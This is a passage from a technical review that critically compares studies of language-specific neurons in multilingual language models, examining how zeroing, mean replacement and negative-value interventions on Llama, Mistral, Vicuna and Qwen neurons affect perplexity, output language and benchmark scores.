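The random controls show that the models can do without a typical 0.13 percent of their neurons, but the controls cannot rule out that the chosen neurons are vital for every language. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) masked three neurons, not chosen for any particular language, in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. When asked basic factual questions in English, such as what the capital of France is, the model then produced garbled characters and broken syntax.

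The table does not show how well Vicuna summarizes English or Spanish articles when its Chinese neurons are off, so it is unknown whether the collapse is specific to Chinese. The team could have made the English comparison, since it reports that the intact models score 13.1 and 13.5 on English summaries.

ROUGE-L also gives almost no credit for a good summary in the wrong language, so Vicuna would score close to zero if it answered a Chinese or Russian prompt in fluent English. In French and Spanish, though, an English summary would usually share some names and numbers with the reference, so scores like 0.24 suggest something worse than a switch to English. Zhao and colleagues say they chose summarization to show that the output can lose all meaning, and the scores are consistent with that. Switching off about a thousand neurons does not usually cause such a complete loss. *The Transfer Neurons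 Hypothesis* reports that deactivating 1,000 neurons in Mistral-7B, chosen by a different rule, made the text less fluent but did not turn it into complete gibberish.

### Which layers do the damage

The paper's other experiments do include English. Zhao and colleagues propose that when these models receive a question in, say, Chinese, the early layers convert it into a mostly English internal form, the middle layers solve the task, and the final layers turn the result back into Chinese. They suggest that in the middle layers, attention does the reasoning and the feed-forward blocks supply knowledge from several languages. To test this theory, the team switched off the language neurons in one part of the network at a time.

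Besides summarization, they used three tests. XQuAD consists of questions about a passage, MGSM of school mathematics problems, and X-CSQA of multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The table below gives the change in score, in points. "Target" is the average change when each language is tested with its own neurons off, and "English" is the average change in English across the same sets of neurons. The figures come from subtracting the paper's scores, and a few differ from the changes it prints. For example, the paper gives the English loss in Vicuna's early layers as 0.5 because it prints the change for the Chinese set as +2.0 instead of +0.2.

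| Language neurons switched off | Test | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, target | Mistral, English | Mistral, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | XQuAD | −1.0 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Middle layers | XQuAD | −16.6 | −15.3 | −3.9 | −8.6 |
| Middle layers | MGSM | −13.2 | −9.7 | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| All except middle attention | MGSM | −1.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −8.0 |
| Middle attention only | X-CSQA | −24.1 | −9.2 | −10.5 | −8.6 |
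| Middle feed-forward only | X-CSQA | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.4 |
| Final layers | XLSum | 0.0 | −0.9 | +0.3 | −1.5 |

The early-layer result looks like a real loss of language. In both models, scores fall by over seven points in the target languages and by about one point in English. Switching off random neurons in the same layers changes the average scores by at most one point.

The team chose where the early layers end by trying several boundaries on the Chinese part of XQuAD and keeping the one that hurt Chinese most while sparing English. In Vicuna, switching off the Chinese neurons in the first six layers lowered the Chinese score by only 0.4 points, but including the next two layers raised the loss to 10.6. In Mistral, the team set the boundary at the sixth layer, where English lost 0.3 points. At the eighth, English would have lost 3.8. The Chinese result is therefore partly a product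 of the search. The German and Spanish results are a fairer test because the team did not use those languages to choose the boundary. In Vicuna, switching off the German neurons still lowered the German score much more than the English one (9.6 points against 1.8). Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered Spanish by 3.3 points and English by 1.4.

In Vicuna's middle layers, by contrast, switching off neurons chosen for German, Chinese or Spanish lowers XQuAD scores slightly more in English than in the target languages. The Spanish set does the most damage, cutting the English score from 57.5 to 29.5. On MGSM, English loses 13.2 points and the target languages lose 9.7, but English started from a higher score and keeps about a third of it, while the target languages keep about a quarter of theirs.

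Most of this damage to English comes from switching off the attention neurons in the middle layers. On MGSM, English is nearly unharmed when the team leaves these on and switches off every other language neuron. On X-CSQA, switching off only these lowers Vicuna's English score by 24.1 points, from 57.8. English loses more than the target language for all five sets of neurons. Switching off the Spanish set lowers English to 20.4, about chance on X-CSQA's five-option questions. The strangest result is for German, where switching off the "German" attention neurons lowers English by 23.0 points and German by only 0.4.

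Differences in starting scores exaggerate the gap on this test too. Russian starts at 26.0 in Vicuna, only six points above guessing, so it could not have lost much. But English still loses a larger share of its margin above guessing, about 64 percent compared with about 47 percent for the target languages.

In their slides, *How do LLMs handle multilingualism?*, the researchers acknowledge that English is "also destroyed" when they switch off both attention and feed-forward neurons in the middle layers. They take this as support for their theory that the models reason in English. If the models use some of the same neurons for Chinese questions and for English, switching those neurons off will harm both. This may explain why the damage extends beyond Chinese, but it gives no reason to call these neurons Chinese.

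Mistral's middle layers are harder to interpret. On MGSM, switching off their language neurons lowers the English score by 7.8 points and the target-language scores by almost the same amount. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowers English by 6.8 points but the target languages by only 2.3. Subtracting these random losses leaves 1.0 points in English and 5.6 in the target languages, so the damage is more selective than it first appears. This correction is rough, because the random loss in English is surprisingly large and comes from a single score on a test where one question is worth 0.4 points. On X-CSQA, by contrast, English loses 10.5 points when Mistral's middle attention neurons are switched off, but only 1.0 when random neurons across the middle layers are switched off.

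These results suggest that PLND selects both neurons that the model needs for a particular language and neurons that it needs for almost any text. The selected neurons in the early layers and the middle feed-forward blocks are mostly ones the model doesn't need for English, but many of those in the middle attention blocks, at least in Vicuna, are needed for English too. Switching off the whole set removes both kinds, and both losses hurt the target language.

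None of these experiments shows which neurons caused the summaries to collapse. The only neurons tested separately on XLSum were those in the final layers, two of 32 in Vicuna and three in Mistral. Switching them off lowered scores in the target languages by 0.9 and 1.5 points. The full intervention lowered scores by about 26 points, so nearly all of that loss must come from the earlier layers or from the combined effect of damage in several places. The final-layer test also excluded neurons associated with English, whereas the full intervention did not. Since the full set includes the middle attention neurons, it would be surprising if Vicuna could still summarize English articles well with its Chinese or Spanish neurons off. Mistral's English summaries are harder to predict because it keeps much more of its English in the middle-layer tests.

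A training experiment also suggests that the sets are mixed. Zhao and colleagues took the base version of Mistral and trained only its Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili neurons, using 400 documents in that language. Average scores in those languages rose by about 2.2 points. English rose by 3.5, although the training text contained no English. Training random neurons did not improve English. The researchers see this as evidence that languages have distinct neurons. But if training the Thai or Swahili neurons improves English more than it improves Thai or Swahili, at least some of those neurons must also affect English.

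### Neurons shared with English

Zhao and colleagues address the possibility that their sets of language neurons include general-purpose ones. In an appendix, they test Mistral on MGSM again, starting with the intervention that harmed English least, which switches off all language neurons except those in middle-layer attention. They then repeat it with some of the shared neurons left on.

| Neurons switched off, outside middle attention | English | Target languages |
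|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 26.3 |
| All language neurons | 46.2 | 18.3 |
| All except those shared with English | 45.8 | 20.2 |
| All except those shared by all six languages | 45.6 | 18.7 |

The appendix gives two conflicting descriptions of the third row. In one sentence, only the neurons shared with English are switched off, but in the table's heading and the later discussion, those neurons are left on, as shown here.

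The researchers argue that if the shared neurons handled general reasoning, leaving them on would have preserved the scores in the target languages. Those scores still fell by 6.1 points, so they conclude that the shared neurons belong to particular languages too. This does not follow, because the neurons that Chinese does not share with English were still off, and losing them could lower the Chinese score whatever the shared neurons do. The comparison with all six languages is even weaker evidence, because those shared neurons make up only 0.02 percent of the model and leaving them on changed the target languages' average by 0.4 points.

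The English column better supports the researchers' view. When the neurons shared with English are off, English scores 46.2, no worse than in the intact model. If Mistral needed these neurons to do mathematics in any language, the English score should have dropped, so they are probably not general-purpose, at least on this test. But the experiment covers only the neurons that already looked selective. It leaves out the middle attention neurons, which looked general because switching them off causes most of the damage to English in the other experiments.

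The same result casts doubt on PLND's measure of importance. The shared neurons qualified as English neurons because removing each one noticeably changed a layer's output on every English document. But removing all of them at once did not visibly harm English performance on MGSM. So a neuron can consistently change a layer's output even if the model doesn't need it for the task.

The overlap between languages' neuron sets also depends on the model. The appendix reports much less sharing in BLOOMZ, a model built for 46 languages, but gives no scores for BLOOMZ after deactivation. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, applied essentially the same rule to 20 models. The neurons shared by all six languages it studied were about as numerous as the remaining neurons of any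 one language. In recent models such as Qwen2.5, removing the shared neurons did far more harm than removing the remaining ones, while in LLaMA-1 and other early models the two groups mattered about equally. The appendix's conclusion may therefore hold for some models of Mistral's generation but not for newer ones.

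## Zeroing and mean replacement compared on the same neurons

Tang's team and Zhao's team both switched neurons off by setting them to zero, so their results can't show how much of the damage comes from the zero itself. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tests this by running the same text twice, first with a language's neurons set to zero and then with each neuron's gate fixed at its foreign mean, which is its average over the other six languages. The researchers used three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, and the same seven languages as Tang's team. In each model they tested the neurons that LAPE selects and the neurons that their own method selects.

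### Selecting neurons by the overlap of their activations

LAPE only uses how often a neuron's gate exceeds zero in each language. The new method compares the full range of gate values, including negative ones. The researchers ran 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per language through the model and made a histogram of each neuron's gate values in each language. If $p_j^k(v)$ is the resulting density of values $v$ for neuron $j$ and language $k$, the overlap between languages $k$ and $k'$ is

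$$S_j[k,k']=\int \min\bigl(p_j^k(v),\,p_j^{k'}(v)\bigr)\,dv .$$

The overlap is the area the two curves share. It is 1 if the neuron behaves identically in both languages and 0 if it never takes the same value in both. Suppose a neuron's gate is below 0 on 10 percent of French tokens, between 0 and 1 on 20 percent, and above 1 on 70 percent, while the shares for English are 60, 30 and 10 percent. Adding the smaller share in each range gives 10 + 20 + 10 percent, an overlap of 0.4. The researchers did the same with 400 narrow ranges per neuron.

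They then split the seven languages into two groups, choosing the split that minimizes the highest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. They assign the neuron to the languages in the smaller group. A neuron that responds differently to French than to the other six languages is assigned to French alone, and one that responds similarly to French and Spanish but differently to the rest is assigned to both. The neuron qualifies only if the highest overlap is below a threshold, about 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B. In that model, 2,972 neurons qualified for a single language and 654 for two or three, together 0.8 percent of the total.

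The method finds neurons that LAPE misses. If a neuron's gate is usually around −0.2 on English text and 0.5 on text in the other six languages, LAPE counts it as inactive in English and about equally active in the rest, so its entropy is high. The new method assigns it to English. Of the 188 neurons that the new method assigns to English alone in Llama, 70 percent have a negative average on English text.

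Other measures of how much two distributions differ in shape select nearly the same neurons. Two measures that also increase with the distance between the values select many more neurons, and the selectivity of the whole set drops by roughly half.

### The losses in Llama and Qwen

The table shows the rise in NLL, in nats, on Wikipedia text in the target language and, in brackets, the factor by which perplexity grows. The researchers used different Wikipedia text to select the neurons. "Overlap" means the neurons that the new method assigns only to the target language.

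| Model and target language | LAPE, zero | LAPE, foreign mean | Overlap, zero | Overlap, foreign mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 0.004 (1.00) | 0.004 (1.00) | 0.011 (1.01) | 1.466 (4.33) |
| Llama, Chinese | 0.280 (1.32) | 0.332 (1.39) | 0.006 (1.01) | 0.009 (1.01) |
| Llama, French | 0.121 (1.13) | 0.141 (1.15) | 0.297 (1.35) | 1.208 (3.35) |
| Llama, Spanish | 0.066 (1.07) | 0.075 (1.08) | 0.165 (1.18) | 1.843 (6.32) |
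| Llama, Vietnamese | 0.406 (1.50) | 0.918 (2.50) | 0.881 (2.41) | 1.662 (5.27) |
| Llama, Indonesian | 0.239 (1.27) | 0.336 (1.40) | 0.419 (1.52) | 0.605 (1.83) |
| Llama, Japanese | 1.724 (5.61) | 2.169 (8.75) | 0.834 (2.30) | 1.596 (4.93) |
| Qwen, English | 0.004 (1.00) | 0.004 (1.00) | 0.013 (1.01) | 0.564 (1.76) |
| Qwen, Chinese | 0.150 (1.16) | 0.146 (1.16) | 0.106 (1.11) | 0.128 (1.14) |
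| Qwen, French | 1.458 (4.30) | 1.948 (7.01) | 1.527 (4.60) | 1.918 (6.81) |
| Qwen, Spanish | 0.821 (2.27) | 0.997 (2.71) | 0.595 (1.81) | 1.519 (4.57) |
| Qwen, Vietnamese | 2.790 (16.3) | 3.240 (25.5) | 3.733 (41.8) | 4.368 (78.9) |
| Qwen, Indonesian | 1.253 (3.50) | 1.566 (4.79) | 1.091 (2.98) | 1.191 (3.29) |
| Qwen, Japanese | 3.185 (24.2) | 3.402 (30.0) | 2.968 (19.5) | 3.235 (25.4) |

Zeroing a language's LAPE neurons can do a lot of damage or almost none. In Llama, it multiplies Japanese perplexity by 5.6 but raises Spanish perplexity by only 7 percent. The number of neurons doesn't explain the difference. Indonesian has the largest set, with 1,057 neurons, but zeroing it raises the loss by only a seventh as many nats as zeroing the 871 Japanese neurons.

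The loss depends just as much on the model. French loses 0.121 nats in Llama and 1.458 in Qwen, although Qwen has fewer French neurons (667 against 822). The researchers don't explain this gap. It may arise because the French neurons' gates average 2.88 on French text in Qwen and 0.65 in Llama, so zeroing changes them more in Qwen. But a model can combine large gate values with small output weights, and then the larger change would make no difference.

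Replacing the LAPE neurons' values with their foreign means usually does somewhat more harm than zeroing them. The difference is much larger for Vietnamese in Llama, where the loss more than doubles, from 0.406 nats with zeroing to 0.918 with the foreign mean. In every other row, the foreign mean raises the loss by at most about 40 percent. The usually small difference makes sense because LAPE picks neurons whose gates are seldom positive on foreign text, so their foreign means are usually close to zero. Tang and colleagues would therefore probably have found a similar pattern with foreign means.

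For the overlap neurons, the choice between zeroing and mean replacement can determine whether any damage is visible. In Llama, zeroing the Spanish set raises Spanish perplexity by 18 percent, while replacing its values with the foreign mean multiplies perplexity by 6.3. For English, zeroing raises perplexity by 1 percent and the foreign mean multiplies it by 4.3. In Qwen, the gap between the two methods is large for English and Spanish but modest for the other languages.

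The replacement value also affects which selection method looks better. Averaged over the seven languages in Llama, zeroing raises the loss by 0.41 nats with the LAPE neurons and 0.37 with the overlap neurons. With the foreign mean, the averages are 0.57 and 1.20. The LAPE sets, which contain 50% more neurons, therefore appear to matter slightly more to the model under zeroing, but the overlap sets appear to matter about twice as much under foreign means. The paper's new overlap method picks neurons whose activations differ most between languages, so a foreign mean moves them furthest from their usual values. The paper's main results all use foreign means and therefore favor its own selection method.

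### Why zeroing spares the English neurons

The 188 English overlap neurons in Llama have an average gate activation of 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on the other languages. For a typical neuron, the English average is half a standard deviation from zero and 1.6 standard deviations from its average on the other languages.

Suppose a neuron has an English mean of −0.10, a foreign mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.40. It adds $g\,u\,w$ to the layer's output, where $g$ is the gate, $u$ the second signal and $w$ a fixed vector. At some English token, $u$ is 2.

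| Gate during English text | Value of $g$ | Distance from English average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual English value | −0.10 | 0 | $-0.20\,w$ |
| Zero | 0 | 0.25 standard deviations | 0 |
| Foreign mean | 0.54 | 1.6 standard deviations | $1.08\,w$ |

Zeroing changes the contribution by $0.20\,w$, while replacement with the foreign mean changes it by $1.28\,w$, over six times as much. Replacement with the foreign mean also makes all 188 neurons send the later layers the signal they usually send for foreign text, even though the text is English.

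Across the English set, setting neurons to the foreign mean moves them about three times as far as setting them to zero, but it raises NLL more than 130 times as much.

This doesn't explain the Spanish result. Llama's Spanish overlap neurons average 1.17 on Spanish and −0.01 on the other languages, so zero and the foreign mean are on average almost the same value, both about two standard deviations from normal. Yet setting the neurons to zero and to the foreign mean gives losses of 0.165 and 1.843 nats, respectively. French is similar, with an average foreign mean of −0.03 and losses of 0.297 and 1.208. The researchers write that the two interventions have relatively similar effects in every language except English, but their own Spanish and French figures contradict this.

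A few unusual neurons may not show up in the averages. About 2 percent of the Spanish set, or roughly a dozen of its 616 neurons, have a negative average on Spanish text, as most of the English neurons do on English. If some of these have large positive foreign means, replacing them could do great damage without changing the set's average much. The LAPE results fit this explanation, because LAPE is very unlikely to select such neurons and both interventions on its Spanish set cause almost the same loss. Repeating the foreign-mean run without that dozen neurons would test this explanation.

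### Random neurons moved equally far

The overlap method favors neurons whose activations differ widely between languages, so replacing their values with the foreign mean always moves them a long way. But distance alone does not cause the damage. In the control described earlier, shifting random neurons equally far raised Llama's loss on the target language by 0.013 nats, compared with 1.198 for the overlap neurons.

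Changing the overlap neurons did more damage than the random shifts in every language, from 15 times as much for Chinese, where the set has only 27 neurons, to 242 times as much for Vietnamese. The random shifts harmed the other languages exactly as much as the target language, while changing the overlap neurons caused a loss of only 0.006 in the other languages. When the researchers halved the random shifts, the loss in the target language fell to 0.006.

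Zeroing the 188 English neurons moves them a shorter distance than mean replacement does, and the damage almost disappears. The damage must therefore depend on the value the neurons are set to as well as on which neurons are replaced. The researchers conclude instead that only the choice of neurons matters, not how far they move. They halved the shift only for random neurons. Doing the same for the language neurons would show how the loss grows between a mild shift and full replacement with a foreign mean.

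Another difference is that the real intervention moves all the language neurons to values that tend to occur together on foreign text, while the control moves random neurons to a combination of values that probably corresponds to no language. The control therefore cannot show whether the model gets worse at French because the French signal is gone or because a foreign signal has replaced it.

### Missing information and misleading information

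*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these two effects deletion and spoofing. Suppose a model relies on one neuron to decide whether to begin an answer in French or English, and both are equally common. Without this information, the model could do no better than give each language a probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, when the answer is French. If the neuron is instead set to its English value, the model may give French a probability of only 1 percent, for a loss of 4.6 nats. The larger loss is a poor measure of how much the model needs the neuron, because most of it comes from the false signal.

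To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace a component $A$ of the model with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\,L\bigl(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\bigr).$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts, $M(X)$ is the model's normal output on text $X$, and $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when $A$ has the value $a$. The loss $L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the average. Any constant deletes all the information the component carries about a particular text, so if one constant does more harm than another, the difference must come from spoofing.

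The choice of replacement value can make a large difference. Li and Janson tested single components of GPT-2-small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant caused 11 percent as much loss as zeroing it and 33 percent as much as replacing it with its average. These components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the percentages may well differ for small sets of neurons.

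The same reasoning gives a lower bound on how much of the loss in Llama comes from spoofing. Zero and the foreign mean are both constants, so the best constant does at least as well as either, even when the loss is measured on the real next token, as NLL is. On English text, zeroing the overlap neurons raises the loss by 0.011 nats and using the foreign mean raises it by 1.466 nats, so at least 99 percent of the increase with the foreign mean must come from spoofing. The share is at least 91 percent for Spanish, 75 percent for French and 48 percent for Japanese. The true shares may be higher, because zero can also be a misleading value.

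The English neurons may still be important. In a test that uses only English text, the language is the same for every input, so a constant can supply that information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes a related point about averages, which remove only the information that varies across the text they are taken from. A neuron could be essential for marking text as English, and fixing it at a suitable English value could still do no harm in this test. To measure whether neurons carry information about the language itself, the test would have to find one constant for text in several languages.

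Replacing values with the target-language mean would help to separate the possibilities, since it removes only the variation from token to token. The overlap study did not measure damage this way. For English, the model probably makes little use of that variation in these gates, judging by the result with zeros, which are close to the usual English values. For Japanese, both zero and the foreign mean are far from the usual values, so these experiments can't show whether the damage comes from losing the constant signal, the variation or both.

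In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments of this kind, Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean replacement slightly more principled than zeroing, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Zero does have a special meaning for a gated neuron, because it removes the neuron's contribution. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that zeroing typically puts a network in a state that did not occur in training.

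A mean can also be an unusual value for a neuron. Suppose French is the target language and a neuron's gate is around 2.9 on Japanese and −0.1 on the other five foreign languages. Its foreign mean is 0.4, which is not typical of any of the six.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend copying activations from another run of the model on a closely matched prompt. In one of their examples, they run the model on the English prompt "The Colosseum is in" and replace some activations with those from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro". Since the topic is the same, any change in the output should be due to the language. For language neurons, matched pairs could come from FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages, which the overlap researchers already use as a second test text. But a sentence and its translation seldom have the same number of tokens, and Li and Janson point out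 that this kind of copying works well only when the two prompts match at nearly every position.

### The same comparison for grammar

A study of grammar appears to show that it seldom matters whether units are set to zero or to an average. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 67 English constructions, such as subject-verb agreement. For each construction, they looked for the 1 percent of units that respond most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. These units are single coordinates of the vector that passes from layer to layer, not neurons in the sense used for LAPE. They then switched these units off and counted how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability.

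Zeroing the units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, and replacing them with a mean lowered it by 7.9. Across the constructions, the drops under the two interventions correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the seven models, at 0.766 in Gemma-3-4B, and at 0.541 in GPT-2 XL.

The mean in this experiment is a single number. The team averaged over all units in all layers, at the last token of the grammatical sentences, and gave that value to every unit it switched off. In the five models with high correlations, this number is within about one ten-thousandth of zero, so mean replacement was nearly the same as zeroing and the results had to agree. In GPT-2 XL, the mean is often clearly different from zero, and the two interventions gave different results. This is consistent with the Llama results, where the LAPE neurons have foreign means near zero and switching them off mostly causes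 about the same loss under both interventions.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues intended the mean to represent a unit's typical value on grammatical sentences, but an average over all units may not be typical of any of them. That could explain why setting randomly chosen units to the mean lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, while zeroing them lowered it by 1.7. Using the mean made the grammar units look much less special, even though it lowered accuracy about as much as zeroing did when applied to them. The gap between grammar units and random units was 5.9 points with zeroing and 2.1 with the mean.

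### Selectivity

Replacing the overlap neurons' activations with foreign means does little harm outside their own language. In Llama, the average loss is 1.198 nats in the target language and 0.006 in the others, a ratio of about 200. In a separate comparison, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports a selectivity of 274 for the overlap neurons and 23 for LAPE's. The paper doesn't explain why 274 is higher than the ratio of the averages, but both are far above LAPE's 23. In Aya-23-8B, a model built for multilingual use, the selectivity is 254 for the overlap neurons and 24 for LAPE's.

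About a fifth of the neurons that LAPE selects in Llama do more damage to the target language than all the rest, and the rest do nearly all the damage to other languages. Of the 4,587 neurons, 989 are in the overlap sets, which contain the neurons that both methods select. Replacing only these 989 raises the loss on the target language by 0.265 nats and on the others by almost nothing. Replacing only the remaining 3,598 raises it by 0.103 nats on the target language and 0.021 on the others, a ratio of 5.

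Chinese is the exception among the overlap sets. Replacing its 27 neurons has almost no effect, because 93 percent of the neurons that the method links to Chinese also belong to another language. The researchers found 232 neurons that belong to both Chinese and Japanese. Replacing their activations with the mean over the other five languages raises the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese, which multiplies perplexity by 3.5 and 2.5. Tang and colleagues had also found that the two languages share many neurons. Llama has hardly any neurons whose replacement harms only Chinese, although replacing 0.05 percent of its neurons is enough to disrupt its Chinese.

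Selectivity also depends on where in the neuron the replacement takes place. When the researchers selected neurons by the product of the gate and the second signal, and replaced that product, the figure fell from 274 to 97 for the overlap neurons and from 23 to 4 for LAPE's. The product is positive on about half of all tokens in every language, so counting how often it exceeds zero does little to distinguish languages.

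### Reading comprehension and arithmetic

The researchers also measured how the foreign means affect Llama's answers. Belebele has 900 four-option multiple-choice questions per language about short passages. MGSM, the mathematics test that Zhao and colleagues used, has 250 problems per language and does not cover Vietnamese or Indonesian. The table gives the drop in target-language accuracy in percentage points.

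| Test and neurons | English | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, LAPE | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Belebele, overlap | 6.6 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| MGSM, LAPE | 0.4 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | – | – | 23.6 | 7.0 |
| MGSM, overlap | 12.0 | −0.4 | 11.6 | 8.8 | – | – | 15.2 | 9.4 |

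Switching off the overlap neurons changes average accuracy in other languages by no more than 0.2 points on either test. In the target language, the losses are only partial. Llama's accuracy on Belebele falls by 4.9 points from its normal 47 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the drop removes less than a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. Over all seven languages, 612 answers changed from right to wrong and 301 from wrong to right.

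These losses seem small for a model whose perplexity in the target language has often grown several times over, and the scoring may explain part of the gap. On Belebele, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four options and count the most probable one as its answer. If the foreign means make all English text less probable, the four English options may drop by about the same amount and keep their order. On MGSM, the model writes out its answer, but it first sees eight worked examples in the target language, and only the last number in its output counts, so it could switch languages halfway through and still be marked correct.

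Another experiment tested whether the model could be made to switch from English to another language. The researchers set English neurons to their foreign means while raising the other language's neurons to their usual values for that language, then identified the output language with an automatic detector. With the 68 English overlap neurons whose average on English text is positive, the model switched in 15 percent of cases. With an equal number whose average is negative, it switched in 76 percent. LAPE's 61 English neurons produced a switch in only 1 percent. The detector does not measure text quality, but the neurons with negative averages clearly affect which language the model writes, even though zeroing the whole English set hardly changes how well it predicts English.

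## Output in another language when neurons are pushed below zero

Setting the English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to zero hardly changed how well the model predicted English text. In *Language Arithmetics*, the researchers let the model write freely to see which language it would use in place of English. They found that zero "does not produce the required effects" here either, so they set the neurons to −1. In Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, nothing from 0 to −2 worked, so they used −2.5.

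The study applied LAPE to these two base models and to two multilingual chat models, Aya-Expanse-8B and Aya-Expanse-32B. It covered 21 languages, using up to 500 megabytes of text for each. The team made five sets of neurons per language by keeping the neurons with the lowest 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 percent of LAPE scores. English again had the fewest neurons. In Llama, its smallest set had 61 neurons and its largest had 151, compared with 1,492 and 5,687 for Tibetan.

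Most of Llama's language neurons are in layers 17 to 28 of 32. To see where the output language emerges, the team used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to each earlier layer. Words in the target language appeared mainly in layers 25 to 30. The neurons therefore act mostly while the model is selecting its output words, and changing them probably affects its output more than its comprehension.

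### Pushing down eight languages in turn

The team took 70 English questions from a collection made for testing the chat model Vicuna and gave them to Llama. They first set the English neurons to −1, then added the neurons of other widely used languages. The ranges in the table run from the smallest to the largest of the five set sizes, with a neuron counted twice if two of the added languages share it.

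| Languages added | Neurons added | Languages in which answers then appeared |
|---|---|---|
| English | 61 to 151 | Spanish, French and Russian, in a few cases |
| French | 269 to 1,786 | mainly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | 945 to 5,665 | Russian, Arabic, Chinese |
| German, Russian, Arabic | 1,078 to 5,424 | Thai, Vietnamese, Chinese |

By the last step, the intervention covers at most 0.5 percent of the model's neurons with the smallest sets and 2.8 percent with the largest. The model still gave some answers in English, Spanish and French after those languages' neurons were pushed below zero. Mistral-Nemo behaved similarly, with a slightly different order of languages.

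After the French neurons are pushed below zero, Russian becomes more common in the output than Spanish or Italian, although the team has not yet pushed down the Spanish and Italian sets. This is probably because related languages share neurons, so pushing down the French set also pushes down some of the Spanish and Italian neurons. Thai and Vietnamese, which appear at the end, were not among the 21 languages, so the team had no set of neurons for either and could have pushed them down only by accident.

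The model always picked its most probable next token (with a mild penalty on repetition), so if the intervention makes English words improbable enough, the model will produce words from another language. This explains the switch without the separate internal "fallback" mechanism for choosing a language that the researchers describe. The order of languages in the table may just reflect how probable each one was to begin with and how many of its neurons were among those pushed down.

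The researchers recorded which language the model answered in but did not grade the answers, so we don't know how often an answer in Thai, for example, was a sensible reply rather than a string of unrelated Thai words. They also report no control in which they set an equal number of random neurons to −1, so it is hard to say how much of the change comes from setting English neurons in particular to that value, rather than any neurons.

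### A value the gate cannot reach

The effect of −1 depends on where in the layer the researchers set it. They describe the place as "the post-activation tensor after the gated projection layer", which most naturally means the gate $g_j$ after the SiLU function, where Tang and colleagues also set their neurons to zero. If so, the gate can only reach about −0.28 by itself, so −1 is about 3.6 times as far below zero, and −2.5 is about nine times as far.

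If $S$ is the set of neurons and $c$ the value that replaces their gates, the feed-forward block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i\notin S} g_i\,u_i\,w_i\;+\;c\sum_{j\in S}u_j\,w_j .$$

Setting $c=0$ removes the second sum, so these neurons contribute nothing. With $c=-1$, the block subtracts $u_jw_j$ for every neuron in the set. A neuron whose gate is usually 0.5 adds $0.5\,u_jw_j$, so setting $c=-1$ reverses its usual contribution and doubles its size.

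An invented example shows why setting the neurons' gates to 0 could leave the output unchanged while setting them to −1 changes its language. Suppose the model is about to begin an answer, and the highest-scoring English word leads the highest-scoring Spanish word by 5 logits. A logit is a token's raw score, and a lead of $x$ logits makes one token $e^x$ times as probable as another. Ten English neurons, each with a gate of 0.5, together supply 3 of the 5 logits, and the rest of the model supplies the other 2. If nothing else changes, the lead depends on the gates as follows.

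| Gate of the ten neurons | Their contribution to the English lead | Total English lead | Language of the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (usual) | 3 | 5 | English |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | English |
| −0.28 (lowest SiLU value) | −1.7 | 0.3 | English |
| −1 | −6 | −4 | Spanish |

With the neurons at zero, the English word is still about seven times as probable as the Spanish one, so the model writes the English word. It still writes English when the neurons are set to the lowest value SiLU can produce. At −1, the ten neurons suppress English strongly enough to outweigh everything else in the model that promotes it.

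Setting the English neurons to zero tests whether the model needs them to answer in English, and mostly it seems not to. The result at −1 shows that these neurons can be used to steer the model away from English, but it is little evidence that the model needs them. The foreign means in the previous section also gave the later layers a misleading signal, but those were at least averages of values that the neurons really take. The researchers call setting the neurons to −1 "deactivation", which hides how it differs from setting them to zero.

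Setting the neurons to zero may still have made English less likely without changing the first word, as in the example. The researchers could have checked this by recording the probability of an English first word at each replacement value, instead of only the language of the finished answer.

The description of where the team intervened is slightly ambiguous. They may have replaced the product $g_ju_j$ instead of the gate, in which case −1 would be a value that the model can produce by itself. This would still push the neurons below zero, since each would add $-w_j$ instead of nothing.

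Mistral-Nemo's English isn't necessarily two and a half times as robust as Llama's, because the effect of a given gate value also depends on the size of $u_j$ and $w_j$, which may differ between the models. Mistral-Nemo also has fewer English neurons, between 32 and 117 depending on the set size, so each one may need a stronger push to produce the same total effect.

### Zero can tip the balance

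In another experiment in *Language Arithmetics*, zeroing did affect the output language. The team translated six short questions, such as "What is your name?", into all 21 languages and tried to make the model answer in a different one. They raised the activations of the desired language's neurons by adding each neuron's average activation for that language:

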